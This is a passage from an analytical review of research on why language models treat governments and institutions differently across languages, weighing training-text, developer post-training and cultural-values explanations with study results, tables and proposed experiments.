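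The researchers partly addressed the concern that the result depends on their set-up. They got largely the same results with a smaller LoRA adapter (rank 8 instead of 32) and with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. But both models are small by current standards, and nobody has run the experiment with full training of a large one. The effect also weakened when the researchers translated the instruction-tuning data into Chinese. Commercial developers train their assistants in many languages, so their post-training may weaken it too.

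Differences in topic may explain part of the gap between scripted and unscripted news. The researchers matched the articles only by broad topics, such as local politics or business and finance. Within local politics, a scripted article might report a speech by Xi Jinping while the unscripted one covers a road-building scheme. The scripted article would then affect answers about China's leaders more, even if both articles had the same attitude to officials.

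General web text also made the model more favourable to China, which is a harder problem for the press view. Chinese web pages may be more favourable to China than English ones, partly because of patriotism and schooling as well as the news. This part of the effect fits equally well with the view that a language carries the values of a whole society. Only the additional effect of news text supports the press view in particular, and the best evidence for it is the extra favourability that scripted news produced.

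All three kinds of text also came from much the same environment. The experiment had no copy trained on critical news in Chinese, such as reports from Taiwan or from Hong Kong before 2020. If the press view is right, such a copy would become less favourable than one trained on general web text. If it also became more favourable, the Chinese language or the subject of China would be a likelier cause than the attitude of the press. Running the experiment with this copy would cost little more than the original.

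### State media in other languages

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that the same route could matter beyond China. Their open dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from state media in 136 countries. They listed the outlets' web addresses and extracted every matching page from FineWeb and its multilingual companion, both of which come from Common Crawl. The dataset therefore covers what is available for training, not everything the outlets publish.

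The table below gives their figures for selected languages. The last column gives the percentage of state media pages that came from controlled outlets. The rest came from independent public broadcasters or outlets without a label.

| Language | Web pages in the collection | State media, % of all pages | Controlled outlets, % of state media pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8 | 58.5 |
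| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8 | 59.9 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3 | 83.3 |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4 | 91.4 |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0 | 94.0 |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2 | 74.8 |

State media make up the largest share of a language's training data when the language has little other text. Russian has far more state media pages than Belarusian, but they make up a smaller share because there is so much other Russian text. Uyghur has only about 30,000 state media pages. That is several times the number of scripted examples that shifted Llama 2, but the comparison is loose because those examples came at the end of training, as the Uyghur pages would not in ordinary pretraining.

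A high share does not necessarily mean that a model learns the press culture of the language's speakers. Hausa is spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger, yet Nigeria's state outlets account for only 323 pages in all languages other than English. Most of the Hausa state media pages must come from elsewhere, probably from foreign public broadcasters such as the BBC, which has a Hausa service. If press text shapes the model's answers in Hausa, some of the influence may come from the BBC.

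Controlled outlets in a language may also oppose the government that rules its speakers. The American broadcaster Radio Free Asia, for example, counts as controlled but has long reported critically on China in Uyghur. The Uyghur figure could therefore include both outlets that praise Beijing and outlets that criticise it. Researchers would need to know which outlets supplied the pages to predict how a model would answer.

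### Publishers that block crawlers

Controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of English-language state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. With labels from 2022, which predate the reclassification of Voice of America, the share rose from 33 to 82 percent over the same period.

The controlled share of state media rose mostly because independent pages disappeared. State media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all English pages. Multiplying these figures by the controlled share shows that controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent of all pages, while independent state-funded outlets fell from about 0.22 to 0.01 percent.

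Li and colleagues identify two abrupt shifts. In 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. In late 2024, the number of independent pages fell to a fraction of its earlier level, while the number of controlled pages changed far less. The researchers think the second shift probably happened because publishers opted out of web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for archives such as Common Crawl. A publisher can opt out by posting instructions on its site for crawlers to stay away.

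Independent publishers have more reason than state-owned outlets to keep their articles out of training data. Many sell subscriptions or want AI companies to pay for their articles, and some, including *The New York Times*, have sued. A government that publishes news to win people over benefits when AI companies copy it. Waight and colleagues note that state-owned outlets often have no paywall and have escaped the financial pressures on news media in democracies.

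The counts cover only state and public media, so they do not show what share of the English news in the collection comes from controlled outlets. Private newspapers supply most of the news in countries such as the United States. Many of them have restricted crawlers, which would lower their share of the collection, but developers can still license their articles or use older copies. A commercial model's training data may therefore contain a very different mix of news than the open web collections do.

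Repeated articles add to the uncertainty. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online can appear many times. Counting each web address once reduces the English part of WorldStateMedia from 79 million to 21 million articles. Models memorise repeated text more readily, so an outlet that stays open to crawlers for years may have influence out of proportion to its number of articles.

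### Two figures for Chinese

Li and colleagues' figure for Chinese, 0.2 percent, is lower than the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found, mainly because Li's team counted pages on state media sites, while Waight's team looked for state-coordinated text on any site. Only 12.2 percent of the Waight team's matches were on known government or news sites, and 12.2 percent of 1.64 percent is 0.20 percent.

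The figures are consistent, but their close agreement is partly luck, because the two teams used different collections and different lists of sites. The 0.2 percent also includes Chinese-language pages from other countries' state media. China's own outlets have about 419,000 pages in languages other than English, which would be less than 0.07 percent of the Chinese collection even if all of them were in Chinese. More than half of the state media pages in Chinese must therefore come from outlets elsewhere, such as those in Singapore and Hong Kong, which the dataset lists separately.

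The comparison shows that counting websites can miss most of the state's text. The figures of 3.4 percent for Turkish and 1.0 percent for Russian may also be underestimates, but by how much depends on how much other sites copy from state media in those languages. In China, censorship and uniform official language encourage such copying, so the Chinese ratio is a poor guide to other countries.

### What censorship removes

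A state can also influence a model by removing text. Suppose that 60 of 100 articles about a minister are favourable and 40 are critical. If censors delete 30 of the critical ones, the favourable share rises from 60 to 86 percent, even though no favourable articles were added. A model trained on the remaining articles will assign a higher probability to praise of the minister than one trained on all 100.

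This route is much harder to measure than the spread of scripted news because the deleted text cannot be counted. Deletion may explain why general Chinese web text made Llama 2 more favourable even after the researchers had removed documents that resembled state-coordinated media. The remaining pages could contain no scripted wording and still come from a web that had lost much of its criticism. But they may also reflect what their writers really think, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

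Two members of the Waight team, Yang and Roberts, studied this idea before today's chatbots existed, in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021). They trained word embeddings on Chinese Wikipedia, which the authorities block in mainland China, and on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia subject to censorship. Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. Words for democracy and related ideas were closer to negative adjectives in the Baidu Baike embeddings than in the Wikipedia ones. The difference also affected a simple program that classified news headlines.

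That study made it plausible that censorship passes into language technology through training text. It could not isolate deletion as the cause, because the two encyclopedias also have different contributors. Many Wikipedia contributors live in Taiwan, Hong Kong or further abroad, and they might write differently about democracy even if nobody censored Baidu Baike. A cleaner test would be to train one model on a set of articles or posts and another on the same set without those that censors later deleted.

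Censorship supports a broad version of the press view, in which government control of the media affects models through all the text it shapes. It gives less support to the narrower idea that models learn deference from newspapers. Deleting criticism changes what a model learns about particular leaders and events, but it does not necessarily teach the model to believe officials.

### Where the influence should be strongest

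Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when three conditions hold:

- The institution produces a large amount of a particular kind of content.
- It phrases its key ideas consistently, so that a model picks them up easily.
- Its language is underrepresented in the training data and spoken mostly in the country concerned.

These conditions are a hypothesis. If it is correct, controlled outlets should have little effect on answers in English, despite their millions of English pages, because so many other people write in English. An effect is more likely in Turkish, because most of its speakers live in one country and controlled outlets supply about 3 percent of its pages. China easily meets the first two conditions but only partly meets the third, because Chinese is one of the best-represented languages after English and people in Taiwan, Singapore and elsewhere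 also write in it.

The conditions can also arise outside governments and the press. In a small additional study, the team looked at 41 different vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries. The results suggest that public health bodies can also influence models, and that it matters whether a language is spoken mainly in one country. A health ministry that publishes the same schedule on many websites meets the same conditions as a propaganda department, although it is giving parents practical information.

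The condition about consistent phrasing also limits what the theory can explain. Repeated wording helps a model learn particular statements, such as the claim that China is a democracy. A habit of deference would have to come from thousands of articles that differ in their wording and in the institutions they cover, but in which nobody questions an official.

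## The view that developers form it after pretraining

A model trained on both deferential and combative newspapers can continue an article in either manner. When a user asks it a plain question, post-training probably strongly influences which manner it uses. According to the developer view, a model's stance towards institutions comes mainly from this stage.

Post-training could also make the stance differ between languages in ways that don't involve newspapers. A company may hire different people to write and rate replies in each language, or follow different national laws. It may also do most of its post-training in English, so that its rules on political topics have less effect in other languages.

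### Seven models before and after post-training

The strongest evidence for the developer view comes from Bladon and Bent, who compared seven base models of 7 to 9 billion weights with the post-trained versions that the same developers released. Three of the developers are Western (Meta, Google and France's Mistral) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu).

The researchers prepared 79 short scenarios in English, French and Chinese. In one, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace and is shot down, killing its crew. One side blames a navigation error, and the other calls the incursion deliberate. The researchers inserted the names of 28 pairs of countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably.

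A model might choose "A" because it comes first, or always side with the defender. To cancel out such habits, Bladon and Bent swapped the order of the countries and varied which one was the aggressor. They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that really favours China should name China for one question and its opponent for the other. The main analysis uses the 31 scenarios in which the answers reversed in this way for at least 70 percent of model-language combinations.

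The score for China is the log-odds of choosing China over its opponent. In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which does not differ significantly from zero. The post-trained version scored +2.91, which converts to odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{China})}{P(\text{opponent})} = e^{2.91} \approx 18.4$$

At those odds, a model would choose China about 95 times in 100, compared with about 46 at the base model's odds.

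Bladon and Bent describe six of the seven base models as near neutral. This description is a little generous, because the six scores range from −0.73 to −0.15, and −0.73 means odds of about two to one against China. The exception, Zhipu's GLM 4, may have had some instruction-style training before its developer released it as a base model. The table shows the English scores for the Chinese-made models.

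| Developer and model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Zhipu, GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan, Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| 01.AI, Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 |

The three Western models moved away from China by 0.72 to 2.04. All seven models except Yi therefore moved in what Bladon and Bent call the maker's direction. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

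Qwen's preference was strongest in disputes over sovereignty, but on average it was about as strong in routine disputes, such as those over trade or espionage, as in politically charged ones. Instructing the model to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the preference from 3.09 to 1.37 on the question of who acted more justifiably, but did not eliminate it. Among invented countries, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most and the English-sounding Bretherland least, while Mistral's model rated Bretherland highest. Neither model could have memorised news about these places, so the preference is more than repetition. But preferring countries that sound Chinese or English is quite different from habitually deferring to institutions.

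### How firm the pattern is

Seven models are too few to establish a link between a model's maker and the direction of its shift. If each direction were a coin toss, the chance of six or more matching the maker would be 8 in 128. Counting equally lopsided results the other way gives p = 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A test that also uses the size of each shift gives p = 0.032, so the evidence is suggestive.

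"The maker's direction" is also a loose idea, since for the Western models it only means away from China. Mistral's post-trained model did not favour France when prompted in English (−1.46), but it did when prompted in French (+0.45). Bladon and Bent present this as a French model whose loyalty appears only in French, but by their own figures five of the other six models also scored above zero for France in French, and Google's Gemma scored higher than Mistral (+0.57). Mistral differs from the others in how much its score changed between the two languages.

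That change is hard to interpret, because Mistral's model rarely gave a usable answer in English. The score uses only the probabilities of the letters "A" and "B", and a model that is about to write "Both countries..." gives those letters little probability. The post-trained Mistral model gave them 9 percent of the probability in English and 60 percent in French, while the base version gave them 0.04 percent in English.

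GLM starts its replies with a new line, and Yi often starts with a bracket, so the researchers supplied these characters before reading off the probabilities. With this correction, Yi moved away from China after post-training, although it had seemed to move towards China without it. When the researchers let the post-trained models explain their reasoning before choosing, the direction of the preference stayed the same in six of seven. The size clearly depended a lot on how the researchers asked, as Qwen's score for China fell from +2.91 to +0.84 and Gemma's went from −1.01 to −4.65.

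A multiple-choice question may also fail to detect what a base model has learned. A base model trained on loyal newspapers might praise the minister whenever it continues a news report, yet split evenly between "A" and "B", because loyal newspapers contain few multiple-choice questions. Post-training teaches the model to answer questions, which alone could reveal a preference it already had. Bladon and Bent cannot rule this out, though they think Qwen is evidence against it, since its base version gave the two letters nearly all the probability and still showed no preference. A better test would have the base models continue the openings of news reports and compare how they portray each government.

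### The base models in Chinese

All seven base models became more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese instead of English. The shifts ranged from 0.06 to 0.81 and averaged 0.32. A shift did not necessarily make a model favour China outright. Qwen's base, for example, moved only from −0.15 to about −0.02. But the press view, unlike the developer view, predicts a shift in this direction before post-training.

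If the directions were independent coin tosses, seven out of seven would give p = 0.016. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the models probably learned from overlapping web text and all received the same translations.

After post-training, five of the seven models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. The average shift was only 0.20 larger than in the base models, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.66). Bladon and Bent's results support the claim that post-training creates or enlarges preferences between countries, but are much weaker evidence that it creates the difference between languages, which the press view is meant to explain.

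The style of the translations complicates both readings. Claude translated the scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and into French in the style of Agence France-Presse, so a model may respond to the style as well as the language. In a test with the post-trained Mistral, the language of the scenario affected the score for China much more than the language of the question did. The score was −3.02 when both were in English, −1.09 when only the question was in Chinese, and −0.03 when only the scenario was. Rewriting the Chinese scenarios as casual messages, or in the style of a Taiwanese newspaper, would show how much the Xinhua style contributes.

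The scenarios also concern who was right in a dispute between states, rather than whether a government deserves criticism at home. A patriotic tabloid may back its country in every border clash and still regularly attack its ministers. A model that had learned from such a tabloid would look biased in this test without being deferential to the government.

### Companies that work in the same language

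Comparing companies that share a country and a language gives better evidence that developers matter. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models in late 2024 to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages, without mentioning opinions. In a new conversation, each model rated how positively its description portrayed the person.

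In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures who stand for equality and sustainability, while Grok was more favourable to those who stand for national sovereignty and central authority. In Chinese, Baidu's model was more favourable than Alibaba's to advocates of central planning. Google and xAI can draw on much the same English-language press, so their models probably differ because of something the companies did rather than because of the press culture of English.

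However, developers also choose the pretraining text, so the differences need not come from post-training. In the 2024 preprint of the same study, Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify the causes. Each model rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences may also come from the ratings.

In the most vivid comparison, American models answering in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Both the developer and the language differ, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

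### Deliberate restrictions in Chinese-made models

Chinese law gives developers a direct reason to shape political answers. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before they release a public service. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, each in 100 separate conversations.

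BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent. Some answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

The Chinese models refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so poor general ability cannot fully explain the gap. Models also refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models and was the only one released before the rules took effect. Its academic origins could also explain its low rate, and Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove that regulation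 caused the refusals.

These results are good evidence that developers control what a model will discuss. They are weaker evidence about how it answers when it does, because refusing to discuss a dissident is different from trusting officials. The regulations also apply to pretraining. They require companies to use lawful training data, and the regulator reported that BaiChuan had dropped questionable sources and tightened its rules for collecting web pages. A difference between Chinese and American models therefore does not necessarily come from post-training.

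When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, much of the public concern was about China's legal power over the company. Waight and colleagues contrast this direct control with influence through training text, which can also reach companies that Beijing does not regulate. They point out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic portray China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Chinese regulation can hardly explain this difference, but the two companies' own post-training might.

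If companies deliberately impose the Chinese government's position, their models should hold to it in every language, but if the training text matters more, the slant should be stronger in Chinese. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's legislature, put ten questions about Taiwan's status to 17 models in English and in traditional Chinese characters. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoid Beijing's stock phrases. Ko reports that Chinese-made models did worse in English, which neither explanation predicts.

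| Model | Passed in Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |

Ko suggests that the Chinese companies may have tuned their English answers for foreign audiences. The evidence for this is very weak. Two of the three gaps in that direction are only one question each, and MiniMax has a one-question gap the other way. DeepSeek Chat's gap is larger. Ko reports p = 0.046 for it, but an exact version of the test, which suits such small numbers better, gives p = 0.125.

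The script is another possible explanation. Questions in traditional characters may lead a model to draw on text from Taiwan and Hong Kong, which would raise its scores in Chinese even if its developers had no plan to influence foreigners. Testing simplified characters would have helped to settle this, but Ko did not do so.

China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports contrary evidence from a larger set of questions. The testing project SpeechMap.ai put 50 sensitive questions to Chinese-made models in English, Chinese and Finnish, and the models leaned more towards the state's position in Chinese. This is consistent with the developer restricting the model in every language and something about Chinese adding to the effect. GPT-5.2's perfect scores in Ko's test suggest that a difference between languages is avoidable, at least on a well-known topic.

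### American values in Chinese-made models

On a simple version of the developer view, each company passes its own country's values on to its models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten Chinese and ten American models. The models rated 36 statements about morality and answered 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified.

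All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, this lean was about ten times as large as the effect of the model's country of origin. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was from China, reduced the lean only slightly. Chinese companies seem to have shaped their models' answers about Taiwan and dissidents far more than their answers about divorce.

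Haslett and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the amount of English in the training data, training on the output of American models, and the common practice of training assistants to avoid harm. Two of these could operate during post-training, so the result does not show that pretraining is responsible. It suggests that a developer may pass on values from elsewhere without choosing to.

The result is less clear for deference to institutions than the title implies. On the moral questionnaire, the American lean came largely from statements about caring for others. When the researchers left out the statements about respect for authority and tradition, the lean grew, so the models' answers to those statements were comparatively close to Chinese ones. The survey questions also did not cover political systems, because the Chinese data lacked answers on them.

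### Political content at each stage of training

Few developers publish both their pretraining and post-training data, but the developers of the open model OLMo 3 do. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used this data to compare the two stages. They sampled English documents from it and had language models classify each document's political leaning and its stance on eight issues, such as welfare and migration. They then tested OLMo's own stance with 239 statements from European voting guides, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement by varying the wording and repeating the questions.

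Political documents made up a larger share of the pretraining data, but the political content of the post-training data was more one-sided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining collection and by 6.3 to 1 in the instruction-tuning data. On five of the eight issues, stances in the instruction-tuning data were significantly stronger than those in the pretraining data. The base model already leaned the same way as its post-trained versions, though its lean was weaker and not significant on two issues.

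This differs from Bladon and Bent's description of base models as nearly neutral. The topics may explain part of the difference, since English web text contains a lot of argument about welfare and probably little that bears on whether Indonesia or France behaved better in an invented airspace dispute. Asking each question thousands of times may also reveal tendencies that a single multiple-choice measurement misses.

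Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the stances in the main pretraining data and those of the OLMo base model, and 0.96 between the stances in the instruction-tuning data and those of the model trained on it. These figures are less decisive than they look, because each rests on only eight issues and the stances in the pretraining collections they examined correlate with one another at an average of 0.96. OLMo would probably match a collection it was not trained on almost as well. The study also covers only English and left–right policy, so it is only indirectly relevant to governments and press cultures.

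### An experiment that would separate the views

A model could learn the content of a slant before post-training, which then sets how strong the slant is. This account is compatible with both views. OLMo fits it, since its stances kept their direction and mostly grew stronger. Qwen may fit it too, if its base model had learned how Chinese texts defend China and post-training made that way of writing the default. The effect could also be larger in one language than another, for instance if assistant training changes a model differently in Chinese and in English.

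The remaining disagreement is about whether different press text would have led to a different assistant. Waight and colleagues varied the news text given to Llama 2 but kept the instruction tuning the same. Bladon and Bent compared finished models without varying either. A decisive experiment would vary both the news text and the instruction tuning.

Researchers could take a partly pretrained open model and make two copies. One would continue pretraining on Chinese-language news that questions officials, and the other on deferential Chinese-language news about the same subjects. Each copy would then receive two versions of post-training, one with Chinese sample replies that question officials and one with replies that defer to them. All the English text would stay the same. The outcome, $G$, is how much more critical the final model is in Chinese than in English, including about invented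 institutions:

$$G = a + bP + cD + d\,PD$$

Here $P$ is 1 for the critical news and 0 for the deferential news, and $D$ is 1 for the critical sample replies and 0 for the deferential ones. If the press view is right, $b$ should be clearly above zero, meaning that the news text still matters after post-training. If the developer view is right, $b$ should be close to zero and $c$ should be large. A large $d$ would mean that the effect of the news depends on the later post-training, as it would if post-training amplified what the model had already learned.

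The experiment would need a realistic amount of post-training, because too little would preserve more of the effects of earlier training and bias the results towards the press view.

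## The view that a language carries its society's values as a whole

On the values view, a model's answers in Chinese depend most on text other than news and sample replies. Novels, school essays, court rulings, sermons and forum threads also show how people speak to a parent, a teacher or a mayor. A question in Chinese would then call up Chinese speakers' general outlook on authority, family and the state, and an answer about a ministry would follow from that outlook. An experiment that varied only the Chinese news and the sample replies would hold all this other text constant.

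The shift that general Chinese web text produced in Llama 2 fits this view. A deferential press may be only one sign of a deferential society, in which case a model's answers could correlate closely with press freedom even if the press had no influence on them.

### Putting a value survey to a model

To test this view, researchers need a measure of each society's outlook, and most use the World Values Survey. Its latest completed wave, from 2017 to 2022, covers 66 countries and territories, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. Three of its questions directly concern deference. Respondents choose which qualities children should learn at home from a list of eleven that includes obedience. They also say whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing and how much confidence they have in the government.

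The last item is awkward for a model because a model has no government of its own. If the question is in Turkish, the model may interpret "the government" as Turkey's. A more trusting answer could then reflect an opinion about that government only.

Human respondents disagree with one another, so a single answer from a model makes a poor comparison. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, therefore had each model give a percentage for every answer option. When the options have an order, the score for one question compares running totals:

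$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_M(k) - F_C(k)\right|$$

Here $K$ is the number of options, $F_M(k)$ is the share of the model's answer that falls on the first $k$ options, and $F_C(k)$ is the same share among the country's respondents. Identical distributions score 1. The table applies the formula to the item on confidence in the government, using invented percentages.

| | A great deal | Quite a lot | Not very much | None at all | Score |
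|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's respondents | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | – |
| Model, in English | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Model, in the country's language | 20 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.93 |
| Equal split | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.87 |

In English, the model's running totals are 10, 40 and 80 percent, and the country's are 30, 70 and 90 percent. The differences add up to 0.6 and average 0.2, so the score is 0.80. Switching to the country's language raises it to 0.93. But an equal split, which takes no knowledge of the country, scores 0.87. A rise in the score may therefore mean only that the model's answers have become more evenly spread.

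### Do values shift with the language?

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential early test using questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. In English, the company's model answered most like people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking it how someone from a particular country would answer could bring its answers closer to that country's, though sometimes by relying on stereotypes. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not reliably bring its answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

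Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found a clearer effect of language. They gave GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE psychological tests in Chinese and English, running each test 100 times per language (Dolan, 2026, *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*). When asked to pick a pair of circles to represent how close a person is to relatives or colleagues, both models picked circles with more overlap in Chinese. In Chinese they also attributed people's behaviour more to circumstances than to personality, and they more often rejected a valid argument because its conclusion was absurd.

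These tests have little to do with the news, so they suggest that models absorb more from a language than its press culture. Walker and Timoneda (2025) extended the idea to politics and found that GPT models gave more conservative answers in Polish and more liberal ones in Swedish. The difference persisted from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But Poland and Sweden differ in religion, law and schooling as well as in their newspapers, so this comparison cannot identify the cause.

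Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, tried to replicate the findings of Lu and colleagues with eight newer models and more items per test. They found no overall effect of language in any of their four main experiments. Language did affect a few models in particular tests, such as GPT-4.1 in two.

Sun and Wang's replication differed from the original study. They wrote their own items because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs, and they made the models justify every answer. In the test on explaining behaviour, their prompts told the model to respond as an average Chinese person, apparently in both languages. That instruction could have hidden a real difference between the languages, because Lu and colleagues had found that a similar one made English answers resemble Chinese ones. But the problem does not obviously extend to the other three experiments.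 The original effect may be limited to older models or to particular tests.

### Do the shifts match the speakers?

If the values view is right, answers in Chinese should move towards what Chinese people think, and answers in Russian towards what Russians think. A difference between languages is not enough to support the view.

Liu and colleagues report that models' answers usually move closer to a country's when the prompt is in its language. The team put 144 survey questions to eight models and compared the answers with those of ten countries, each surveyed in a single language. Matching the prompt language to the country raised the similarity score in over 82 percent of 240 comparisons. The average score for China rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese, and the score for Germany rose from 0.841 to 0.861. These gains are small, and the measure also gives higher scores to vague answers.

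Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (*LLMs and Cultural Values*, 2026) instead used correlations, which depend on the pattern of answers across questions or countries. They put 63 questions to ten models in 11 languages. Models sometimes answer such questions as machines, as when GPT-4 answered that leisure was not at all important to it because it was an AI. For the main analysis, the researchers therefore told the models to reply either as a human or as a person of a stated nationality.

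The preprint *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) gives detailed results for 23 World Values Survey questions. For eight of the ten languages other than English, the correlation with respondents from the matching country was higher than in English. Switching from English to Chinese, for example, raised the correlation with Chinese respondents from 0.24 to 0.38. Russian was an exception, where the correlation fell from 0.30 to 0.23.

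However, the answers in Chinese still resembled those of Germans (0.81) far more than those of Chinese people. Answers to Hindi prompts also matched those of Chinese people slightly better (0.42) than answers to Chinese prompts did. Changing the language seems to have moved the models' answers slightly away from a Western default, without reproducing the outlook of any particular society.

The results on authority are weaker still. The models' answers on whether children should learn obedience hardly varied between languages, with a standard deviation of 2 percent of the mean, compared with 9 percent between the human populations. The study also included Hofstede's power distance index, which measures how far people accept that power is unequally shared. The models' scores had an average correlation of −0.04 with those of the 11 countries when only the language changed, compared with 0.62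 when English prompts stated a nationality.

Models also miss local detail in everyday norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares an international survey of how appropriate people find various behaviours with models' estimates. Even when the researchers used the local languages of 16 societies, every model understated how much the societies differ.

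*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the moral judgments of 13 open-weight models in six languages. One of its datasets contains dilemmas judged by native speakers of each language. The models' agreement with those speakers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If a language carried its speakers' morality, agreement should be about equal across languages, though some of this gap may reflect weaker general ability in Arabic and Hindi.

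The same researchers analysed the explanations that one of the models, Qwen 3.5, gave for its judgments. Reasoning from consequences dominated in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duty was most common. Wording associated with authority made the models less likely to judge an act permissible in English, Russian and Chinese, but more likely in Arabic and Spanish. The values view would hardly predict that Chinese would match English here. However, the word lists used for this result were translated from English and may fit some languages badly.

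Newer models are not necessarily more responsive to the language of the prompt. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to American survey answers whether the prompt was in English or Chinese, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could move towards either American or Chinese answers.

### Language as a cue to who is asking

A question in Japanese is strong evidence that the user is Japanese, so a model could adapt its answer to a probably Japanese reader. It could learn to do this in pretraining, because texts written for different audiences differ, or in post-training, if raters prefer answers that share their assumptions. Either way, it could learn about Japanese readers from English text alone, which contains many claims about Japan.

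If this view is right, naming the user's country in an English prompt should have much the same effect as switching to that country's language. Lu and colleagues came close to testing this when they began English prompts with "You are an average person born and living in China." The answers then closely resembled those in Chinese. But this instruction gives the model a role to play rather than information about the user.

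Liu and colleagues' results have the same limitation. Telling a model in English to pretend to be Chinese raised its average score for China by 0.023, about as much as switching to Chinese did (0.024). Doing both raised it by 0.047, the sum of the two. If the language only indicated the country, it should have added little once the prompt had named China. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found the opposite. Their average correlation with survey answers, measured for each question across countries, was 0.23 with language alone, 0.44 with an English prompt that stated a nationality, and only 0.38 with both.

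Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, directly tested how information about the user affects a model's advice. Three models gave advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, and two judge models rated its individualism from 1 to 5. Some prompts were in English and ended with a sentence such as "I am from India." Others were in the user's language, with or without that sentence.

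In all three models, stating the country in English reduced the individualism of the advice more than switching language did, by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations compared with 0.32 to 0.75. Once the prompt named the country, also switching language changed the rating by only about 0.1 points. It made Claude's advice less individualist and Gemini's more individualist, and neither change would remain significant after a strict correction for testing three models.

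This is the most direct evidence that models adapt to an inferred reader, but the baseline was only ten English answers per model that mentioned no country. The paper's comparisons with the World Values Survey are also unreliable. For example, the paper treats an item about respect for authority as a measure of attitudes to divorce.

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) separated telling a model about the user from asking it to play a part. They asked four models 101 survey questions in seven languages, then measured how far each answer moved from the model's English answer and whether the move brought it closer to those of human respondents. The table gives averages over the four models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

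| Prompt, in the matching language | Distance moved | Reduction in the gap to respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| User says which country they are from | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Model answers as if from that country | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Model predicts how someone from that country would answer | 0.24 | 0.05 |

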